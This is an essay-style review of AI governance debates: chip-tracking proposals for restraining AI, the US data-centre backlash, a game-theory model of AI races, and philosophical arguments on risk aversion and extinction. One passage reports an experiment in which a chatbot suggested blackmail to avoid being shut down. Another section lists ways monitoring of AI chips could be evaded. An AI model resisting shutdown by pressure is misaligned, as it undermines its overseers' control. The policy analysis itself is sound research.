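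Some neglected work becomes more valuable in a cautious society. The companies that signed the accord must hire auditors, so somebody has to decide what a competent audit of an AI company involves. Someone who found a safe way to shorten the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act could make the bill much more useful. Voters who want AI to slow down are unlikely to campaign for either improvement, although without their concern there might be no audits or bill to improve.

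It is hard to tell which row of the table best describes the United States at the end of 2026. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, which should improve the chance of a strong law, but the president could still veto a bill. If that chance is nearer 20 percent than 80, advocates who have already turned to drafting did so too early. But they cannot wait until a law is certain before working on the text, because legislators often make the main decisions well before the final vote.

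### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Governments might decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett) examines how this could happen. He asks whether governments could stop AI development later if they came to think it too dangerous, not whether they should stop it now.

He starts from one possible system of restraint. Governments would ban training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would gather large groups of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each country would check that the others were complying. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

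The system depends on the difference between training a leading model, which may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and running it, which may take only a few. Governments can find a giant data centre much more easily than they can find every small group of chips. But once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor those small groups.

Peter Barnett finds fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint, in four groups:

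- Governments lose track of the chips, for example through smuggling, or can no longer trust the monitoring.
- Developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power, or across many small data centres.
- Someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Restraint becomes politically impossible, within countries or between them.

He judges five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove to other countries that no copies remained. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

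Better methods could also weaken the limit on computing power without anyone breaking a rule. The computing power needed for a given ability falls each year by a factor estimated at between 3 and 60. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, one with the same ability would need about 100 in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about 20 months at the faster rate.

Public opinion could also shift against caution. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI, they will notice what they lose through restraint more easily than the danger it prevents. In Britain, regular users already saw less risk in AI than people who never used it. AI companies will also have more money for lobbying. But job losses or misuse could make people more cautious, as Peter Barnett admits, so caution may either decline from its present level or keep growing.

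This is a serious problem for Matthew Barnett's second premise, that visible progress would give society time to learn and respond. People can see progress without knowing when their last chance to act has come. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will first be able to improve its successors without human help. Society could regulate AI by default, as he predicted, but start too late for the most useful kind of regulation to work.

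*The Closing Window* describes ways in which governments could lose control but gives no probability for any of them, so it does not show that such a loss is likely. Much of it assumes that governments will want very high confidence that nobody is cheating. Governments that would accept less, and rely on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports, have less need to track chips. A new training method could make the proposed limits useless whatever governments do now.

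The steps it recommends are modest compared with a halt. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in a few countries, and pay for research on telling training apart from ordinary use. They would also make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and protect employees who speak out. American and Chinese officials would begin sharing information, in the hope of building enough trust for inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

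The case for these steps resembles Sunstein's case for paying to keep an option open when a harm may be irreversible. Keeping this option open is also dangerous, because a system that can enforce a pause could also enforce the permanent ban that worries Bostrom. The paper calls the costs relatively small but does not estimate them, and chip makers and their customers would surely disagree that some of them are small.

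Chip tracking, at least, already has a political opening. In December 2026, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he denied knowing of any diversion. Congress was concerned mainly with China and Huang's conduct, but better records of where chips go would help with both that concern and a future agreement on AI.

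A system for tracking chips does little to reduce existential risk if governments never want to restrain AI. It therefore becomes more valuable as the public grows more cautious and restraint becomes more likely, even though few voters would think to ask for it.

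## Whether to join a popular backlash against AI

In 2025 and 2026, data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, became the main target of popular anger about AI. Many American voters have campaigned against them, though few have asked for a better way to track AI chips. Some people who worry about existential risk want to join the campaign because politicians respond to it. Others think that stopping data centres would barely slow dangerous AI, and that joining could discredit their own cause.

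### From local disputes to the midterm elections

The opposition began with complaints about electricity bills, water, noise and tax breaks. Lissner (2026), in *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, writes that electricity costs were an issue in Virginia's 2025 election for governor and helped Democrats win seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. Opponents across the country stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Some of these projects may still go ahead, on the same site or elsewhere.

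In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. They cited over 100 local moratoriums and 12 state initiatives, according to Converge Digest. The House version would prohibit new data centres and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes a law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Ocasio-Cortez's House office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The bill looked unlikely to advance in either chamber (WRTV, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

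The midterm elections that November made the idea more respectable. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. One group tracked the positions of 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 wanted tighter rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums (ABC News, *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). Two weeks later, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

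Protests about extinction have been much smaller. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt work on the most advanced AI, drew about 300 people to a London march in February 2026, its largest protest until then. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project ended soon afterwards. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march.

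PauseAI has also grown. About 1,000 people joined its London march on 21 November, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug led another march there against surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that only hundreds attended. These are rough counts of two events, but they suggest that a longer list of grievances does not always draw more people.

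### The argument for an alliance

Advocates of AI safety used to work mostly out of public view, with researchers, officials and executives. Many feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that their low profile left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the groups that organise will shape the result. Biden's executive order on AI supports his view, because it had no large constituency to defend it when Trump revoked it.

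The case for joining the backlash depends on four claims:

- The backlash is large enough to change policy.
- People concerned about existential risk can influence its demands.
- Those demands would lower existential risk if governments met them.
- Joining would not ruin advocates' credibility or turn AI safety into one party's cause.

An alliance could still be worthwhile if the present demands were useless, provided that advocates could persuade the movement to ask for something better.

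The easiest claim to defend is that the backlash is large. Data centres were not among the top issues for most voters in the midterms, so the victories of candidates who opposed them prove little on their own. Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people were voting only on data centres. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, counts close to 40 proposals, mostly in Ohio and Illinois. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the group Conserve Ohio backed restrictions in ten Ohio cities and villages and won in all ten, with more than 70 percent of the vote in several. But measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the rest of the country may be less hostile.

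A large movement against data centres may include few people who are worried about dangerous AI. Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but has spent more than a year correcting false claims about data centres, points to a poll that let opponents give their reasons in their own words. Very few mentioned anything resembling AI safety. Most opponents are therefore not yet asking for protection from extinction, though they may still be open to persuasion.

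### Who would steer the movement

Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that safety advocates would lose control of any popular movement they built. People join movements for specific demands and feel betrayed when those demands change, but useful AI policy has to change often because the technology does. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand.

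Other movements can change direction because they can measure their progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to car design or speed limits in response. A movement against AI can't measure whether the risk of extinction is falling, so Leicht expects concerns that are easier to campaign on, such as jobs, inequality or dislike of big companies, to take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do nothing about catastrophe.

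John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, thinks advocates must reach people by "side roads", such as worries about their children or a local data centre. Extinction ranks last among concerns about AI in public surveys, so advocates may need allies to get it onto the political agenda at all. Leicht's objection is strongest if advocates could pass a policy of their own without joining the backlash.

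The climate movement offers a partial model. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a Social Change Lab report on AI protest, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they all want to slow warming. She is unsure whether people worried about copyright, jobs and superintelligence could agree on a comparable goal. A pause on advanced AI is one candidate, and PauseAI's American branch admits anyone who supports it, whatever their reason. That rule prevents the group's main demand from drifting, even though it doesn't keep members' motives pure.

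Safety advocates seem to have influenced how Bernie Sanders presents the data center moratorium bill, but they have much less influence over the people writing to Congress about it. Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, in February 2026. A month later, his Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* called the bill a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". *Congress*, a form letter that the environmental group Food & Water Watch provides for supporters to send to their representatives, backs the same bill because of water, energy costs and the climate, and never mentions extinction. If Congress passed a weaker law that dealt only with water and electricity, many of the people writing in would be satisfied.

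### Paying for videos

Some safety groups are trying to change what the public worries about. Over the past decade, rich donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a recent turn towards online video. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, and 60 percent of their output in that time must concern AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has funded 30 projects. It plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, which is still very little compared with what donors have spent on persuading elites.

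Working with established creators increases the audience. Videos on the channel run by ControlAI, a British campaign group, received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 combined, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. But views don't show whether people changed their minds or wrote to a politician, and in the experiments on framing, extinction was the weakest motive for action.

Creators seeking viewers also face pressure to be less accurate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but its success shows how creators learn which details to emphasise.

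Masley thinks safety advocates have a particular reason to avoid exaggeration, because they are asking the public to believe something very strange about the future and would lose credibility if caught misstating simple facts about water. He adds that bad statistics would attract people who don't check claims, while a movement that must reason under great uncertainty needs people who do. He knows of no safety group that spreads such statistics. An honest alliance is possible, but advocates would sometimes have to correct their allies in public.

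### What stopping a data centre achieves

Masley's main objection is that local bans do little to slow AI. A company that loses one site usually finds another, since a data centre used for training mainly needs power and empty land. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked centres elsewhere.

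Most of the blocked data centres would have run existing models for customers. Masley says that perhaps a dozen campuses train the leading models, where most dangerous capabilities first appear, and he knows of no local campaign that has stopped one. Restrictions could make AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies continued to train stronger systems. But restrictions may affect training more than this suggests, because companies use revenue from customers to pay for training and can move chips between the two uses. A shortage of computing for customers would eventually leave less for training.

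He also worries that voters will treat a moratorium as the toughest position on AI. A politician who has supported one can claim to have dealt with the issue, and a colleague who then proposes rules for dangerous models has to explain why a second law is needed. This has not clearly happened yet. The strongest federal bills on AI models appeared in the same months as the calls for a moratorium. None has become law, though, so the competition for votes and committee time has hardly begun.

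jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* accepts that moratoriums may merely move construction abroad, but argues that this misses why people support them. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no other way to influence the technology, so they use the leverage they have. This explains the backlash well. It gives safety advocates a reason to offer people better forms of leverage, and no reason to think that the existing one reduces the risk of extinction.

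### Credibility and party

Leicht fears that organising the public would make genuine public concern look fake. He thinks that when the Senate dropped the proposed freeze on state AI laws, senators believed they were hearing from ordinary voters. Supporters of the freeze could have dismissed the voters' calls if safety donors had organised them.

Opponents now make this accusation. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, applied it to protests in September 2026, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. The accusation has not stopped politicians from responding to the wider backlash, perhaps because nobody could plausibly have manufactured majorities of 70 percent in Ohio towns. It is more likely to hurt groups with few supporters and well-known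 donors. That gives safety advocates some reason to join an existing movement rather than build their own.

Violence is a more serious danger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. An OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and PauseAI condemned the attack. Opponents of data centres face the same problem. That month someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indiana councilman and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

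Research on other movements suggests that a radical wing can help moderates if the public can tell the two apart. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups. Leicht doubts that the public would distinguish between AI safety groups that share donors and a name. He prefers small organisations that represent particular people, such as young people or artists, and praises Encode, a youth group. Encode later helped sponsor California's law on the largest AI developers, which is some evidence for his view. But the law was fairly mild, and small groups may be unable to win anything as demanding as a pause.

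Once American voters associated climate policy with Democrats, many Republicans turned against it, and the same could happen with AI. So far, voters are less divided on AI than politicians are. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was moving too fast, though the gap between them was 22 percentage points. Conserve Ohio won one of its large victories in Urbana, the seat of a heavily Republican county. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. He then supported one before winning the governorship. The Future of Life Institute has found allies for a declaration on AI from Steve Bannon on the right to Sanders on the left.

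The national campaign, however, is becoming more Democratic. Democrats spent more than three times as much as Republicans on advertisements about data centres, and they lead the push for a moratorium in Congress. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, presents the issue as a way for the party to win over rural and conservative communities. If Democrats make the campaign their own, Republican leaders will have a reason to oppose it, and their voters may follow. Safety advocates who join by supporting the moratorium bill risk this more than those who work with groups like Conserve Ohio.

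### When a pause is in a country's own interest

Even a united American public could not stop other countries from building superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium argue that each country does best by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that this is true only if governments think losing control of the technology would do them fairly little harm.

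In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses proceeds safely but more slowly. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, which is a catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If s is the chance that a winner keeps control (1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races), state i's expected payoff against state j is

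P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

Suppose the states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, so W is 1 and losing safely is worth 0. With moderate technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2 in the paper), racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent. Its payoff is then 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 if it pauses too. The table gives one state's payoffs for three values of C.

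| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

When C is 0.5, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. When C is 1.5, each state wants to do what the other does, so a pause is stable if they trust each other. When C is 2.5, each should pause even if the other races. These incentives change when C is about 0.76 and about 2.17.

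These thresholds are low. A C of 2.17 means catastrophe is about twice as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, and most people would surely put extinction much lower than that. Governments may keep racing because they doubt that catastrophe is so likely. If a government thought racing carried only a 1 percent risk but brought the same gain in speed, C would have to exceed about 25 for that government to match a rival's pause.

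A lead for one side also makes agreement harder. If the stronger state would win 75 percent of the time on equal terms, it should pause while the weaker state races for values of C between about 0.58 and 1.64. The weaker state has less to lose by racing, because it would probably be beaten anyway.

The model leaves out cheating and assumes that only two states decide, and only once. It also assumes that a pause ends with somebody building superintelligence safely, which is why a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. A permanent pause might be worth less to both. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, American polls, the international safety summits and Biden's order, which is no longer in force, as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. The polls don't measure opinion in China. Two of the seven authors also list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation.

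The model still helps identify which kind of public pressure would matter. A campaign that persuaded officials in both countries that they could lose control of AI would change their estimates of C and of the probability of catastrophe, while anger about AI's water use would change neither. Elections can also make a pause attractive to politicians for domestic reasons, but if that happened only in the United States, one country would pause while the other raced.

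### A national moratorium when computing moves abroad

That possibility is the hardest challenge for the Sanders bill. Kanchwala reports in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* that analysts expect tighter rules to delay some projects and cause others to relocate. Under a national ban, companies couldn't relocate within the United States, so they would have to build abroad or wait.

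The effect of a moratorium on AI computing depends on how much of the computing moves abroad, as an invented example shows. The world plans to add 100 units of AI computing next year, 70 of them in the United States. A moratorium blocks those 70, and some share of them moves abroad immediately. A one-year delay in reaching the planned 100 units gives researchers time to lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If all the blocked computing moved to countries with weaker safety rules, the risk would rise by half a point. If only part of it moved, the increase would be proportionally smaller.

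| Share that moves abroad | Delay | Risk removed by the delay | Risk added by the move | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 month | 0.08 points | 0.45 points | +0.37 points |
| 65% | 4 months | 0.32 points | 0.32 points | None |
| 30% | 11.5 months | 0.96 points | 0.15 points | −0.81 points |

With these numbers, the moratorium lowers existential risk only if less than about 65 percent of the computing moves. Nobody knows what share would move, or how much more dangerous it would become. The added danger would depend on who runs the computing and where, for example an American company in Norway or a Chinese company in China.

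The bill tries to limit relocation by controlling exports of AI computing equipment to countries that lack comparable protections. Masley, who expects little from state moratoriums, says a national one with strict export controls might be good policy. The controls would have to cover American companies' foreign projects and remain effective despite smuggling, and they would not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

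The example also favours the moratorium because it assumes that progress comes only from new computing. The bill would leave existing data centres running, and *The Closing Window* estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls at least threefold each year. Companies could therefore keep training stronger models on the chips they already have. If they also spread new computing across many small foreign sites, governments would find it harder to monitor.

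The bill might do more good as a bargaining tool. Companies that wanted to build again would have a strong reason to accept a law on dangerous models, even if the moratorium had slowed them little. But the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a provision that ends the moratorium when Congress passes AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. Congress could therefore end it with a law about electricity prices and worker retraining. Safety advocates who support the bill would need to make model testing and a power to halt dangerous training conditions for ending the moratorium. If they failed and most of the computing moved abroad, the moratorium would probably leave existential risk about the same or slightly increase it.

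## Whose attitude to risk should decide for everyone

In the dispute over data centres, both sides treat public opinion mainly as a source of political power. When most people reject a plan for reducing existential risk, their opposition can make the plan harder to carry out, but it may also be evidence that the plan is mistaken. Even if the plan would work, its supporters may have no right to impose it on everyone else.

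If most voters oppose an expensive programme against engineered pandemics, officials who see the opposition only as an obstacle will make the programme cheaper or explain it better. Shulman and Thornley reason partly in this way when they warn that voters would remove a government that demanded too much of them. Officials who also treat the opposition as evidence will become less confident that the programme is worth its price, much as a donor should ask whether other people neglect a cause for a good reason. How far their confidence falls should depend on how voters reached their view. People's judgements about extinction change a great deal with the wording of the question, so a single poll is weak evidence. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who studied recombinant DNA research in 1976 heard from both sides before reaching a judgement, so a judgement like theirs is harder to dismiss.

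Officials need some form of public consent even when they are right about a risk, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when she knows an operation would help. Governments can't ask each citizen for consent to a risk that everybody shares, and doing nothing also endangers people, so the most they can offer is a collective say. A collective say doesn't give every organised group a veto. The activists who pressed for an end to mRNA contracts, for example, spoke for only a minority.

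The hardest disagreements are between people who accept the same facts and want the same things but differ in how much risk they will take to get them. Neither side is necessarily mistaken, but somebody still has to choose. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that choosing as cautious people prefer could have an alarming result.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A concave utility function cannot describe every cautious choice. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives an example based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would choose a guaranteed small benefit over a gamble with a 98 percent chance of the same benefit, a 1 percent chance of a large one and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people might prefer a 1 percent chance of the large benefit to a 2 percent chance of the small one. If S and L are the utilities of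 the small and large benefits, the first preference requires 0.02 × S to be greater than 0.01 × L and the second requires the opposite, so no utility function allows both.

Rank-weighted decision theory does allow both, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the version that Pettigrew uses. To value a gamble, we start with its worst outcome, u₁, and add each possible improvement:

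V = u₁ + R(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. The function R describes the chooser's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) is p², p³ or any higher power, a chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts for less, so bad outcomes get extra weight.

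Suppose extinction is worth 0, and preventing it would give humanity a 75 percent chance of a future worth +100 and a 25 percent chance of a future so miserable it is worth −100.

| Attitude to risk, R(p) | Weight on the good future | Weight on the bad future | Value of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75% | 25% | +50 |
| p² | 56.25% | 43.75% | +12.5 |
| p³ | 42.2% | 57.8% | −15.6 |

Someone who cubes the probability therefore prefers extinction, even though a good future is three times as likely as a bad one. The preference switches at a power of about 2.4. Cubing is very cautious by everyday standards. A person who valued every pound equally and cubed probabilities would swap a 50 percent chance of £100 for £13 in cash.

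### The argument for a quiet end

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similar result with much milder risk aversion. He challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to make sure that humanity has a long future and that the lives in it go well. He imagines a donor who can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount without causing pain. He considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows each future's weight if R(p) = p^1.5.

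| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely and each of the other futures more likely in proportion. By ordinary expected utility, a donation adds about a billion happy years of life. But with the weights in the last column, the miserable future counts for almost five times as much as the happy one, despite being 100 times less likely. Under those weights, the donation does more harm than good, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation is better. Pettigrew considers this level of caution moderate. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would value a 50 percent chance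 of seeing 100 new species about as highly as seeing 35 for certain.

He doesn't ask anyone to act on this conclusion. He says he doesn't know whether to accept it, reject the longtermist's way of measuring goodness, or give up the idea that morality is about producing the best consequences.

His result holds for any initial probability of extinction, as long as the power is at least 1.5. He also considers adding value for art, science and other achievements that only the happy future would contain. With a power of 1.5, this reverses the ranking if it makes the happy future about two and a half times as valuable. With a power of 1.6, even an eightfold increase does not reverse it.

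The probability of the miserable future matters much more. If it were 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 10 million, even people who squared or cubed probabilities should give to the Happy Future Fund, because the added chance of a mediocre future would outweigh the added chance of misery. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak even used her theory to defend the opposite priority, arguing that we should spend a fixed sum on averting extinction before spending it on the health of people alive today.

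A cautious person also has better options than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. In the example with a 75 percent chance of a good future, raising that chance to 80 percent makes survival worth +2.4 even to someone who cubes the probability. Attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war, disease or reckless technology, since a voluntary end would require everyone to stop having children. If such an attempt failed to kill everybody, the survivors might live in the miserable future it was meant to prevent.

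These replies defeat the practical case for extinction, but not the weaker and more plausible claim that the more weight people give to the worst outcomes, the more of their effort should go to preventing a lasting dystopia rather than extinction. Such a dystopia would also be an existential catastrophe. Measures that reduce extinction risk by making dystopia more likely, such as permanent mass surveillance, will look especially bad to people who give the worst outcomes more weight.

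### Odd advice from the theory

Rank-weighting can lead people to make choices that are certain to leave them worse off. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher who, on each of two days, can either see 49 new species for certain or bet on whether the winter migration has started. The first day's bet yields 100 species if it hasn't, and the second day's yields 100 if it has. A slightly cautious birdwatcher who considers each day separately refuses both bets and sees 98 species, although accepting both would have guaranteed 100.

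He answers that a birdwatcher who knows about both days will plan for them together and accept both bets. A birdwatcher who learns about the second day only later has made no mistake. People who follow ordinary expected utility theory can also end up with a losing pair of bets if they receive new evidence in between.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer a case that is harder to explain away. The civilisations on two planets will either both become utopias (70 percent) or both become dystopias (30 percent), worth +100 or −100 each. Someone who squares probabilities values each civilisation at −2, and so would rather both ended. The people of one planet can end their own civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has a 50 percent chance of being feasible and would let them end the other one too. They lose nothing by waiting and may be able to end both. But under the theory, ending their civilisation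 now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, because adding a middling outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory.

The theory also seems to conflict with public opinion, even though its main appeal is that it fits the choices ordinary people make. The people Coleman and his colleagues surveyed wanted more effort to prevent extinction, and presumably few of them would welcome extinction as protection against a 1-in-10-million chance of misery. This gives longtermists little support, since most people would also reject giving up a million lives today for a tiny increase in the chance of a billion-year future.

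### Choosing for people who disagree about risk

So far the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example of eight hikers roped together. Their leader can continue to the summit over a dangerous stretch, where they would all be badly injured if she fell, or turn back safely. She has no time to consult the others. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but she knows that three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. If so, cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight when a decision might seriously harm them.

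Buchak had proposed a stricter rule. If we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should choose as though they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she uses this rule to argue for giving more weight to the worse possible consequences of a climate policy, while still counting the better ones. She presents it as an alternative to the precautionary principle that takes account of the downsides of precautions.

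Pettigrew thinks her rule goes too far, because even a one-in-a-million chance that a person would refuse a risk could settle the matter. His own principle combines the attitudes of everyone the decision might harm. Common attitudes count for more than rare ones, and cautious attitudes get more weight than their numbers alone would justify. Cautious people still don't have a veto. Some reasonably think nuclear power too dangerous, but a government may build reactors if a large enough majority disagrees. When a decision affects who will exist, the principle combines attitudes within each possible population and then across populations, favouring caution at both steps. Most people in experiments are averse to risk, and Pettigrew expects future people to be similar, so the principle may require even a bold donor to choose the Quiet End Foundation.

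He suggests averaging people's R functions but doesn't say how much extra weight the cautious should get, and that weight can determine whether survival or extinction ranks higher. Suppose three-eighths of humanity cube probabilities and the rest use ordinary expected utility. If everyone counts equally, the 75 percent chance of a good future makes survival worth about +25. Extinction would rank above survival only if each cautious person counted more than five times as much as each of the others.

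Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that the hiking example supports the principle. The leader may instead have a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is. The duty counts strongly against the Quiet End Foundation. The hikers can turn back uninjured, but extinction would deprive everyone alive of the rest of their lives, and hardly anyone has agreed to that.

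They also question why a donor should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is just a person's way of pursuing their goals, nobody else seems to have much reason to adopt it. They say legal proxies and elected representatives may be exceptions. This matters because governments make many of the decisions about existential risk, so a cautious public has a stronger claim on its government than on a private donor. But a company that exposes the whole world to a new danger still has to answer the objection about harming people without their consent.

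A collective rule can also override a choice that everyone prefers. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a gamble on a fair coin gives one person either a gain of 12 units of well-being or a loss of 8. Ann, who is neutral about risk, would take the gamble, while Bob, who is more cautious, would decline it. In the first option, Ann gets the gamble and Bob gets nothing. In the second, Bob gets the gamble and Ann gets 1 unit for certain. Both prefer the first, but the second produces 1 more unit in total however the coin lands. Pettigrew replies that anyone who wants the greatest total would choose the second, whatever their theory of risk. He is right, but the example shows that maximising total well-being and respecting people's attitudes to risk are separate aims.

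Those aims are even harder to combine when we consider future people, because our choices affect who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now or in ten years. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up timid. A child born later would be a different person, who would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up bold. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the resulting child, because a timid person would have waited and a bold one would have taken the gamble.

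Mogensen generalises the problem in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022). He argues that no known way of combining people's interests both gives acceptable results when the population can vary and fits a plausible ideal of respect for their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew describes this as a tension between Buchak's reasons for her rule and the total utilitarianism he applied it to.

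He had already considered whether people in a long, happy future might evolve to be bolder, which would weaken the case for caution. He answered that those people would be lucky, and that people in the miserable future would have the stronger claim. This reply to the worry about evolution is sensible, but it doesn't provide the method for combining attitudes to risk that Mogensen says is missing. Without one, a government can find out and act on only the attitudes of people alive today.

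### Whether researchers may decide for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp are more concerned about who makes these decisions now. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a moral outlook that few people share. This outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in humans developing into enhanced beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of well-being, so they think creating more happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

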